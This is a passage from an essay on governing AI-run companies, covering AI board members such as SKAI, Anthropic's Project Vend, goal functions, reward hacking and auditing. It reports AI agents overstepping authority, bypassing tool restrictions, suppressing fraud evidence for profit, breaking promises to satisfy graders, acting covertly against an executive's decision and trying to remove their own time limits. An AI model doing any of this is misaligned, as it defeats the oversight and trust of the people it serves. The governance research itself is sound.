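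Its explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared that model's weaknesses. The same problem would affect Petrin's fused board, in which a single program both proposes and approves decisions. A simple procedure worked better than the AI superior. When Anthropic made Claudius check costs and delivery times before answering a request, its prices and promises became more realistic.

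People still had to step in. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department. Claudius accepted this and announced that a member of staff had become the actual head of the business, so the people running the experiment had to take back control. Anthropic reports that the agents needed "a great deal of human support" but doesn't count the interventions, which makes it hard to compare the shop's profits with what a human shopkeeper would have earned.

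Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, goes further: its AI agent hires staff. But all these businesses are closer to Armour and Eidenmüller's single-function self-driving subsidiary than to a large company. They show that AI agents can handle routine trade fairly well when customers are honest, and that they improved considerably within a year.

### Vital and SKAI

The best-known AI directors have produced far less evidence than these experiments. When the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures appointed Vital in 2014, Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that the algorithm would vote on investments like any other member. INSEAD Knowledge repeats this, although legally Vital was only an observer. The firm's spokesman told Business Insider that the appointment was meant to "draw attention" to developing Vital as an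 independent decision-maker.

The firm's managing partner later credited Vital with saving the fund from collapse by steering it away from "overhyped projects", according to Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He may be right, but he had promoted the appointment, and nobody knows which projects the human members would have chosen without Vital.

In *First in the Region* (2 October 2025), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented its AI system, SKAI, as an independent director "with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

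Official records treat SKAI as a board member. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* dates its election to 26 September 2025 and records that it took part in six of the seven board meetings in the rest of that year. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (May 2026), a stock exchange notice, gives the board's size as "eight people". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven humans and SKAI, so the exchange's figure is correct only if SKAI counts as a person.

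The board decides by simple majority. If all eight members vote and their votes have equal weight, SKAI can change the result only when the humans split four to three. For example, if four of them favour a bond issue and three oppose it, the proposal passes five to three with SKAI's support, but if SKAI opposes it, the vote is tied and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. Such close votes are probably rare, because the prime minister chairs the board and the government is the fund's only shareholder.

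It is less clear how SKAI votes. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025), a lawyer in Kazakhstan, asks who would sign its ballot when the board votes by correspondence, and whether its vote would count towards the quorum. He also notes that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors, which could expose the board's decisions to challenge. In 2025 the board voted by correspondence sixteen times and met in person only five times. SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one must have been by correspondence, and somebody presumably submitted its ballot. The fund's report on the board lists attendance but not how each member voted.

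*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the government's account of SKAI's first meeting, describes a report by SKAI but no vote. SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge. The number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497 over the same period. A member of staff could have presented the same figures. A director supervising procurement might have asked why more money was going to fewer firms, but the account mentions no such question from SKAI.

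SKAI's independence is also doubtful. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as a "tool" for better-informed decisions. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news agency Fergana that people would write SKAI's instructions and that the public would never learn what they were. These doubts apply Enriques and Zetzsche's objection about who controls the software to a real board.

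Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap", was one of the managers its board supervised. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the authorities detained him on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Three weeks later the country's president criticised the fund for ineffective boards of directors, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Omirgazy, 2026). These events don't prove that SKAI failed, because Zhakupov was detained only on suspicion and SKAI could detect wrongdoing only in records it was given. But there is no public evidence that SKAI has improved the board's supervision either.

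Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, a more modest role as a board observer without a vote. The minutes record what it contributes. If the company published these minutes, shareholders would learn more from them than they do when a company gives an AI a vote and nobody reports how the AI uses it.

### Loyalty, accountability and mediation

The trials mostly measured competence. Directors must also be loyal, which is hardest when somebody powerful wants the wrong decision. The INSEAD and Wharton experiment was not designed to test loyalty, and its AI board did not have to judge a chief executive who had chosen the software and selected its papers to protect a bonus.

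Project Vend came closer to testing loyalty, though by accident. Claudius had no salary or friendships to protect, yet it kept giving its owner's money to whoever was talking to it. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Conflict-of-interest rules cover directors who gain something from a bad decision, so they would not have applied to Claudius. A chief executive might find it easy to win over an AI director with the same weakness, especially if the chief executive's staff talked to it every day and the shareholders hardly ever did.

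The trials could not test accountability, because the software had nothing at stake. Human managers take care partly because losing their jobs would also mean losing income and reputation. When the virtual board dismissed GPT-4o, the model's part in the game ended, with no further consequence for it. The business bore the losses from Claudius's discounts.

The assessors found the AI board weakest at mediation. They thought it handled structure and detail well but fell short on the informal and personal side of governance, such as building trust. Even a human board would have had little mediating to do in a case discussion, because no real shareholders or employees were awaiting its decision.

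The Institute of Directors NZ's *The AI director that never cast a vote* describes an experiment in which a non-voting AI director treated a family company's €600 million reserve as money to put to better use. The human directors kept the reserve because it allowed the family to refuse a takeover or outside investors, even after a bad year.

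## Can directors govern a company by setting its objectives?

If an AI system had been managing the family company, the directors would have had to write their reason for keeping the reserve into the system's objective beforehand and indicate how much the family's independence was worth. Directors' two jobs under AI-run management would be setting objectives and auditing the results. Whether setting objectives gives them any power depends on how well they can state what they want and whether the system then pursues it.

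### From "best interests" to a goal function

People can apply the vague phrase "the best interests of the company", the standard in section 93 of the German Stock Corporation Act, because they know roughly what companies are for. When in doubt, they can ask colleagues, and a court can decide afterwards what the phrase required. Armour and Eidenmüller list what a self-driving corporation's goal function would have to settle in advance: how much the share price counts, over what period, which other goals matter and how to measure them, which goal takes priority in a conflict, and what further constraints apply.

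The discount rate in a goal function can alone decide whether a company makes an investment. Suppose a drug company can spend $10 million now on research that will bring in $15 million in ten years. If the goal function discounts future money at 3% a year, the $15 million is worth about $11.2 million today, and the system funds the research. At 5% it is worth about $9.2 million, and the system does not. Finance departments already make such calculations, but a human board can overrule the result because a director thinks the research will produce something nobody has forecast. The board has few chances to do this when a system applies the rate to thousands of projects.

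Vague wording also helps directors work together when they disagree. A director who cares most about dividends and another who cares most about the workforce can both accept "the best interests of the company" and argue over cases as they come up. To write a precise goal, they would have to settle their disagreement in advance, for cases neither has seen.

### Whose interests?

Armour and Eidenmüller think the goal is easier to write where the law requires directors to maximise shareholder value than where they must also weigh the interests of employees, creditors and others. That is true up to a point, but even the research example, which concerns only shareholders, depends on a disputed discount rate. An investor who plans to sell next year would choose a different rate from a pension fund with young members.

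A stakeholder goal needs many more numbers of this kind. Closing the factory discussed earlier would add $3 million to profits and eliminate 200 jobs, so a system would close it if its goal function valued a job at less than $15,000. Directors who keep a factory open never have to state such a figure, and most would hate to. Stating it has merits, because employees and shareholders could see what the board had chosen, and the company would treat similar factories alike. But the system would also apply that figure to a factory in a town with no other large employer, unless whoever wrote the goal had made an exception for such towns.

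People disagree about what a corporation is for. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of about 200 American chief executives, announced that it would drop its statement that a corporation's "primary purpose" was to serve its shareholders, as the legal scholar Lipshaw recounts. Bruner (2020) argues in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation* that people still have to choose how to develop and use these technologies, and that the choice needs a conception of corporate purpose "external to the technology itself". This holds however capable AI becomes. A system could calculate how each possible value placed on a job would affect profits, and it could survey every employee, but the board would still have to pick the value.

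"Purpose" has a second meaning that can hide this choice. *The Purposive Transformation of Corporate Law* contrasts the traditional question of who benefits from a company with a newer idea of purpose as a mission that inspires staff and customers. Delaware's draft law would require an AI-run company to file a purpose, such as running a taxi, which is closer to a mission. A board could put "make lifts that never injure anyone" at the top of an AI system's instructions without settling who gets the money.

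### Dashboard myopia

Even directors who agree on what they want may be unable to measure it. Dashboard myopia, the tendency to focus on what is easy to measure, can also hide a company's effects on outsiders. Armour and Eidenmüller consider this myopia a problem even when shareholder value is the only goal, and a worse one when a company has several goals.

Suppose policy A earns a company 10 and does harm worth 1 to people outside it, while policy B earns 12 and does harm worth 6. The goal function is the company's profit minus whatever harm the company measures.

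| Share of the harm measured | Score of policy A | Score of policy B | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | B |
| One third | 9.67 | 10 | B |
| All | 9 | 6 | A |

If a board measures a third of the harm, it can truthfully say that its AI system takes outsiders into account, but the company still makes the same choice it would have made for profit alone. The choice changes only when the board measures more than 40% of the harm.

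Counting each unit of measured harm three times works if the company misses two thirds of the harm under every policy, but it can fail if the share missed varies. Suppose the company measures all of A's harm and only a sixth of B's. Each policy then shows a measured harm of 1, the scores after tripling are 7 and 9, and B wins again. A system searching for high scores will tend to find policies like B, because unmeasured harm doesn't lower a policy's score.

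More capable AI may make this worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites experiments published in 2022 by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which more capable agents often exploited flaws in their stated goal, scoring higher on it than weaker agents did but lower on the true goal.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies a partial remedy from economics to AI. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when somebody has several tasks and only some can be measured, it may be better to reward the measurable ones weakly or not at all. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend too much time on test practice, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. For an AI-run company, this suggests giving the system a profit target instead of telling it to earn as much as possible. If the board asks for a profit of at least 10 and then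 for the lowest measured harm, both policies qualify. The system picks A even when the company measures only a third of the harm, because A's measured harm is 0.33 and B's is 2. But a target of 11 would rule A out. Directors therefore need to know roughly what profit is achievable, and they would usually have to learn that from management or the system.

### Why every objective has gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, explain why better drafting will not solve the problem. They compare the reward that designers give an AI system, the score it learns to increase, with a contract between an employer and a worker. Both are meant to make a person or system act as someone else wishes, and both have gaps for similar reasons.

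| Why contracts have gaps | Why AI rewards have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every event | Nobody can foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money |
| Courts cannot verify some conditions | Engineers do not know how to train for some goals |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a mismatch between the reward and what people want is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to earn a high score by circling the targets without finishing the race.

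Gaps do much less damage in human contracts. If a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room and a vase stands in the way, the worker will walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. Law, custom, shame and the fear of dismissal supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will need AI that can consult such outside norms, as people do. Programming in a particular community's values would not be enough, because the right answer depends on the case. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, for example, the worker might be right to break the vase.

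In 2018 this was mainly a research agenda. Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, so directors could instruct one to pursue the company's best interests and let it work out what that means. This weakens Armour and Eidenmüller's expectation that companies will have to define their goals precisely, but it also gives the model discretion that a precise goal would have removed. The model would then write many of the new chapters of the corporate contract that Enriques and Zetzsche picture the board writing.

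### What a few words can change

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) tested how language models use this discretion. Eight models acted as financial assistants to a fictional manufacturer. Each read a document with a possible sign of danger and a reassuring explanation from a company expert. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still too low to require reporting.

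In some trials, the models also received a paragraph that made profitability their primary objective and warned them against both needless alarms and missed risks. It did not tell them to play down danger. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without the paragraph and 60.5% with it. With the paragraph, they also rated the same facts as less serious. They acknowledged the risk in nearly all their written reasoning, but under the profit objective they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it.

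A follow-up with four models compared different objectives. The share of judgments that accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 8.3 percentage points under a bare profit objective and by 7.2 points under "sound business judgment". It rose by 6.4 points under both a stakeholder-aligned objective and one combining profit with safety, though these two results fell just short of conventional statistical significance. An objective of safety alone made almost no difference. Directors may therefore not avoid the problem by choosing balanced or lawyerly wording.

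The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so accepting a reassurance was not necessarily an error, and a board warned about every concern would soon stop reading the warnings. When the danger was clear, every model raised it. Three of the eight models barely reacted to the profit objective, which suggests that a company could avoid much of the effect by choosing its model well. The drop in warnings still matters for directors, because a board that asks for profit may hear less about the harm caused by pursuing it, and so have less reason to reconsider the objective.

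### Do AI systems pursue the goals they receive?

Armour and Eidenmüller assume that algorithms "simply optimize a given goal function". If they are right, a board that set the right goal would have little else to worry about. Recent evidence partly supports this assumption, because many AI agents that misbehave are pursuing their assigned task too hard.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. In more serious incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, but added that the models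 never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercises, except when they tried to abandon the task altogether. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to maximise a company's profit. In most instances, they suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company.

Armour and Eidenmüller had warned about this kind of rigid pursuit of an objective. Human employees can do the same, as when a salesman bribes a customer to meet his sales target. A board could add constraints to the objective, but some AI agents have worked around technical restrictions, so a constraint does not guarantee that an agent will obey it.

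A different finding is harder to reconcile with their assumption. Many AI systems learn by trial and error from a grader, an automated process that scores what they do. A system might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader rewards, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

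An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a late version, after more training, the figures were 87% and 9%. Both versions tended to favour the grader over the company's leaders, and the late version did so much more strongly.

These versions had no safety training, and the tests mostly involved programming, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a commercial product would break a promise to a board. But finished models show the tendency too. Højmark and colleagues note that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

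The result matters for directors because Højmark and colleagues count anyone or anything that monitors a system in use as a grader, not just those involved in training. Suppose the board of a lift company says that safety comes before profit but examines only the profit margin each quarter. A system that had learned to satisfy its grader might treat the margin as the real objective, as ambitious executives often do.

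Models can also resist a decision openly made by the person in charge. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude, playing an internal assistant called Atlas, found conflicting results in a safety test of a forthcoming AI model. It alerted the fictional chief executive, who decided to release the model anyway. Atlas replied that it respected his decision, but continued to work on the matter behind the scenes. Its instructions had told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", so it may have been obeying one instruction at the expense of another. Some directors would approve of its motives, but they could not rely on its assurances, so they could not be sure that their decisions would be followed.

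So an agency problem can return between the board and the system. Directors cannot solve it with bonuses or shares, because these do not motivate the system. But unlike with a chief executive, they can test copies of the system on the same decision hundreds of times, under different objectives, before giving it any power.

### What would make goal-setting a real power?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to put one's choice into effect, and real authority, the capacity to do so. A board that approves an objective once a year has formal authority, but it has real authority only if it can change an objective that turns out to be wrong soon enough for the change to matter.

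Parties to a contract often leave questions open because they expect to know more later. A board could do the same, starting with a cautious objective and revising it as it sees what the system decides. In Armour and Eidenmüller's scheme, each revision would have to stay within the legal corridor of permitted goals. The system's pace makes it difficult to revise the objective in time. If the system sets 500 prices a day and the board meets every two months, it makes about 30,000 pricing decisions between meetings. Most of these are easy to reverse, but a ten-year supply contract remains binding after the objective changes.

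Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the more speculative concern that a sophisticated system might withhold information that it expected people to use to rewrite its goal. One possible answer is to design systems that are uncertain about their objective and therefore value human correction. Directors cannot build such a system, but they can ask a supplier for evidence that its model accepts changes to its objective.

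Stop conditions would help with decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, the board could require the system to halt and ask before it signs any contract worth more than $5 million, or after any serious injury. The system should not be able to alter these limits. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. The limits should also be hard to sidestep, for example by signing two $4.9 million contracts with the same supplier. It would be safer for the company's bank to enforce the $5 million limit and to add related payments together.

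The system could also decide for itself when to consult the directors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that its willingness to do so might be a sign that it shares the directors' aims, but they recognize that a system could ask often about matters on which it expects agreement and stay silent about the rest. The directors therefore need their own list of decisions that the system must bring to them.

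Who drafts the objective also matters. If the chief executive's staff write it with the supplier, the board may receive a long technical document with the discount rate in an appendix. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to prefer a rate of 5% to one of 3%, and few directors would guess that the difference cancels the drug company's research. Directors would understand the choice better if their own adviser ran both drafts on the company's fifty largest decisions of the past year and showed where the results differed. A director with no opinion about a discount rate may still have a firm opinion about whether the company should have dropped a particular drug.

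No draft of the objective covers everything that affects the model's decisions, because the developer has already shaped the model's behaviour in training. When the developer releases a new version, the company's decisions may change even though the board has not changed the objective. The adviser could run the same fifty decisions again before the company switches, if the contract lets the company keep the old version until the directors have seen the results.

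## Can directors audit decisions made by AI-run management?

Running a system on fifty past decisions shows directors how it would probably behave. Once it manages the company, the other half of their job is to find out how it actually behaves. An audit here means that someone independent of the system and of the executives who look after it checks whether its decisions were lawful, sensible and in line with the board's objective.

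### What there is to check

Armour and Eidenmüller's account of data governance provides four things to audit: the data, the choice of model, the goals, and how the company deploys the system. When AI runs management, the list also includes individual decisions, which people used to make, and incidents in which a decision does harm.

| Subject | What a part-time director can check | What specialists can check | What may escape both |
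|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which records the system reads | Whether those records are complete and accurate | Records nobody has told them about |
| Model | The supplier's contract and test results | How the model handles the company's own cases | How the developer trained it |
| Goals | The written objective | Whether decisions change when the objective does | Whether the system is really trying to satisfy its grader |
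| Deployment | Which decisions it may make alone | Whether its permissions match that list | Decisions that staff informally leave to it |
| Individual decisions | A few of the largest | Random samples and unusual cases | The real reason for a decision |
| Incidents | Reports of serious harm | The order of events, from the system's logs | Harm that nobody has reported |

Directors can audit few of these decisions themselves because they have so little time. Suppose a pricing system makes 30,000 decisions in the two months between board meetings, and checking one takes ten minutes. A director who spends seventeen hours a month on the job, the figure Alces gave for the largest multinationals, could check about 200 of them in that time if they did no other board work.

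A sample of 200 is useful for some purposes. If a share *p* of all decisions is faulty, a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one faulty one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a director checks 200 of 30,000 decisions at random and one in a hundred is faulty, the chance of picking at least one faulty decision is about 87%. If only three of the 30,000 are faulty, the chance is about 2%. Sampling will therefore probably catch a common fault but miss a rare one, even though the rare fault may ruin the company. Directors can also review all the largest transactions, but a decision that involves little money, such as postponing a lift inspection, can still be disastrous.

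A reviewer who picks a faulty decision to check may still not recognise the fault. If the system never saw the lift company's open complaints, its decision to postpone the inspection may look reasonable to anyone who reads the same file. The reviewer also cannot rely on the reasons the system gives, because they may have had little to do with its decision. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

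### A committee for the algorithms

Since a full board cannot audit these decisions itself, both the optimists and the sceptics would give the work to a committee. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that the usual nomination, pay and audit committees let a few independent directors with the right expertise discuss a subject in technical detail. A data governance committee could do the same if its members were recruited for their knowledge of technology.

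Armour and Eidenmüller cite figures showing that only 3% of US boards had a technology committee in 2013 and under 7% had a compliance committee in 2017. Boards usually gave compliance to the audit committee, which already had a long list of tasks, and Armour and Eidenmüller thought this a poor way to deal with data governance.

Enriques and Zetzsche make a similar proposal because they worry about who controls the software. Executives had traditionally chosen the technology, except in banks, where risk committees increasingly reviewed the algorithms used to manage risk. Existing technology committees concentrated on cyber-attacks and breakdowns. As far as Enriques and Zetzsche knew, none monitored the conflicts of interest of the people who chose the software.

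They would extend a committee's remit to negotiations with software developers, the terms of the continuing relationship, the design settings of crucial algorithms, and perhaps the pay of the company's own coders. Pay matters because coders, like suppliers, have a reason to please whoever pays them. In a company that rents a general-purpose model, the coder's equivalent is whoever writes the model's instructions and connects it to the company's records. That person may be an assistant in the chief executive's office who has had no contact with a technology committee.

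Enriques and Zetzsche want the committee to supervise the choice of software and leave the choice itself to management. They argue that managers know the business in detail and that a committee between them and the developers would slow everything down. They also admit that independent directors know less than managers and have imperfect incentives. They thought that reviewing an algorithm afterwards achieved little, because a reviewer could feed it data and look at the output but could not reproduce the conditions in which the company had used it. Reviewers still test rented models in much this way. They can now run thousands of cases cheaply, which helps, but the test cases may differ from the company's real ones.

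### How many boards have the expertise?

Technology committees have become more common since 2013, though most boards still don't have one. In *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, written for the accounting firm EY, Henderson and Smith (2026) report that 17% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index have one, up from 10% in 2018. Most of the others have assigned technology to an existing committee, usually the audit committee, the arrangement Armour and Eidenmüller disliked.

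More companies now report having AI expertise on their boards. In 2026, 37% of S&P 500 companies told shareholders that at least one director had experience with AI, compared with 11% in 2022. But only 5% of all directors had such experience, and companies decide for themselves what counts. A director who once sat on the board of a software firm might qualify without being able to judge whether an AI system had been tested properly.

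Disclosure is much rarer outside the largest companies. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from the shareholder voting adviser ISS, covers 3,048 American companies. Only 245 of them (8%) disclosed that the board oversaw AI, and 9% disclosed an AI policy. More companies, 481 (16%), disclosed a director with AI skills, so at least 236 of those disclosed no board oversight of AI.

ISS also warns about boards that rely on a single AI expert. In the five sectors with the most AI-skilled boards, only 128 companies had two or more directors with AI skills. A single expert is a weak safeguard because the other directors cannot tell whether she is right when she says, for example, that the pricing system is sound. If she leaves, the board may have to accept management's word until it finds a successor.

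The biggest companies report board oversight of AI more often. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) found that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed such oversight in their 2025 shareholder documents. About a third of the S&P 100 had assigned it to a particular committee. *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026), on the same site, puts the share at nearly half for the Fortune 100, a different list of large companies.

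All these figures measure what companies disclose, so they may understate or overstate how closely boards supervise AI. They also describe companies that people run with some help from AI. If 5% of directors have relevant experience now, few boards could audit a system that made the top-level decisions.

A committee also needs written information to review. Guidance for directors on the legal website Mondaq suggests a regular report that lists the company's important uses of AI, ranks them by risk, and identifies any that involve sensitive data or decisions about customers. It recommends that one senior officer compile and validate the report. Such a list would at least show where the company uses AI, which many boards apparently do not know. But the officer would normally report to the chief executive, so a board that relied on this list alone would still depend on management for its information.

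### Telling shareholders who controls the technology

Enriques and Zetzsche recommend only one change in the law, requiring listed companies to disclose how they govern their technology. They reject licensing the technology, partly because regulators would have too little expertise and partly because a system might behave differently in a trial than in use. If the system kept learning, the regulator's assessment would also soon be obsolete. They also reject forcing companies to publish their code, because competitors could copy it and outside experts could not judge it without the company's data, which the company has good reasons to keep private.

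Under their proposal, a company would disclose each year whether a board committee oversees the technology, whether any director is an expert in it, how the company sets the coders' pay, and how the board supervises the way the software is designed and upgraded. Having to describe these arrangements would give directors a reason to set them up, and securities law would discourage false claims about them. Shareholders could compare companies and press the worst ones to improve.

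A more useful disclosure for AI-run management would identify who can change the system's instructions, who decides which records it sees, and who can switch it off. A shareholder needs no technical knowledge to see the problem in a sentence such as "the chief financial officer may amend the system's instructions without informing the board". Investors would probably notice such a sentence, because they now use AI to read company documents. One investor told Henderson and Smith that "there is no hiding in the footnotes anymore".

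Disclosure of this kind helps shareholders find companies where managers have too much control over the technology. It does not show whether the system's decisions were good, so somebody still has to check them.

### How well do people check machines?

People who check the work of automated systems tend to accept it even when they have evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it affects experts as well as beginners. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, they got only 46% right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

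Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a twenty-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. The trial was small, but it is the closest of these studies to a director's situation because the advice came in fluent prose.

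These doctors were specialists working on single cases in their own field. A director reviewing a supply contract has less relevant knowledge and less time. But directors often review a decision months later, after a loss has shown that something went wrong, and a large loss is easy to notice. Automation bias matters most for decisions whose results are not yet known, which are the ones the board could still change.

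Rules that require human oversight usually assume that people can do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the tasks the policies give them. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to introduce a faulty algorithm. He would require government agencies to present evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

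A board could apply Green's test to its own reviewers by planting errors. Suppose the audit committee adds 20 decisions known to be wrong to the sample, and the reviewers catch nine, a detection rate of 45%. If they also report five genuine faults, the sample probably contains about eleven. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, but it is more useful than no estimate. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted also have a reason to keep looking.

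Another AI system could read all 30,000 pricing decisions without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But it might have the same blind spots as the first system, as Anthropic suspected of the AI "chief executive" that supervised its shop. A model from a different developer would be safer, and the committee could test it with the same planted errors. People could then concentrate on the decisions on which the two systems disagreed. This is probably the most realistic way to examine so many decisions, although nobody would examine a mistake that both systems made.

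### What an outside auditor can see

A board that lacks the expertise to audit AI-run management can hire outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for the developers of the most advanced models, and much of the proposal would also suit companies run by such models. It distinguishes four levels of assurance. The lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information that the company provides. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at the whole organisation. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

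For now, an auditor cannot promise a board that management has not deceived it, though a board worried about its executives would want that assurance most.

An assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows what an evaluator can learn from access to internal information. METR, a non-profit evaluator with what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access", examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks studying performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

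Access also allowed METR to question Anthropic's own account of its risks. METR received a private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August, along with a good deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that a previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew on a staff survey with problems of sample size and wording. A board would want an auditor willing to write criticism like this about its client.

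According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help other developers. Readers therefore learn much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its main conclusions freely and could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

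The missing evidence matters because the conclusion depends on judgment. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently, so they can only decide how far to trust METR.

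The directors of an AI-run company could insist on seeing everything about their own company's use of AI, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive full audit reports even when the public gets a shortened version. But if the company rents its model, the directors are outsiders to the developer, like any other reader of METR's assessment. A single customer could hardly persuade a developer to open its training records, but the thousands of customers using the same model could share the cost of one audit and would have more bargaining power together.

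Another difficulty is keeping auditors independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people should have to wait before moving between the auditor and the industry. In an AI-run company, it would also matter who hires the auditor. If the chief executive chooses both the AI system and its auditor, the auditor has the same reason as the software supplier to please the chief executive.

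Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model, companies change the surrounding software, and users change their behaviour. They suggest that auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that a pricing system obeys the law might lapse whenever the supplier updates the model or somebody edits its instructions. METR's assessment took longer than the two months between board meetings in the earlier example, so a board that relied only on occasional audits might often be reading about a system that had since changed. Continuous automatic checks could partly fill the gap between audits.

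### Boards have never understood everything

One objection to these concerns is that AI is no different from the other things directors have always supervised without understanding. The board of an aircraft manufacturer does not check the stress calculations for a wing, and few bank directors could rebuild the bank's risk models. They rely on specialists, and nobody concludes that these companies are ungovernable.

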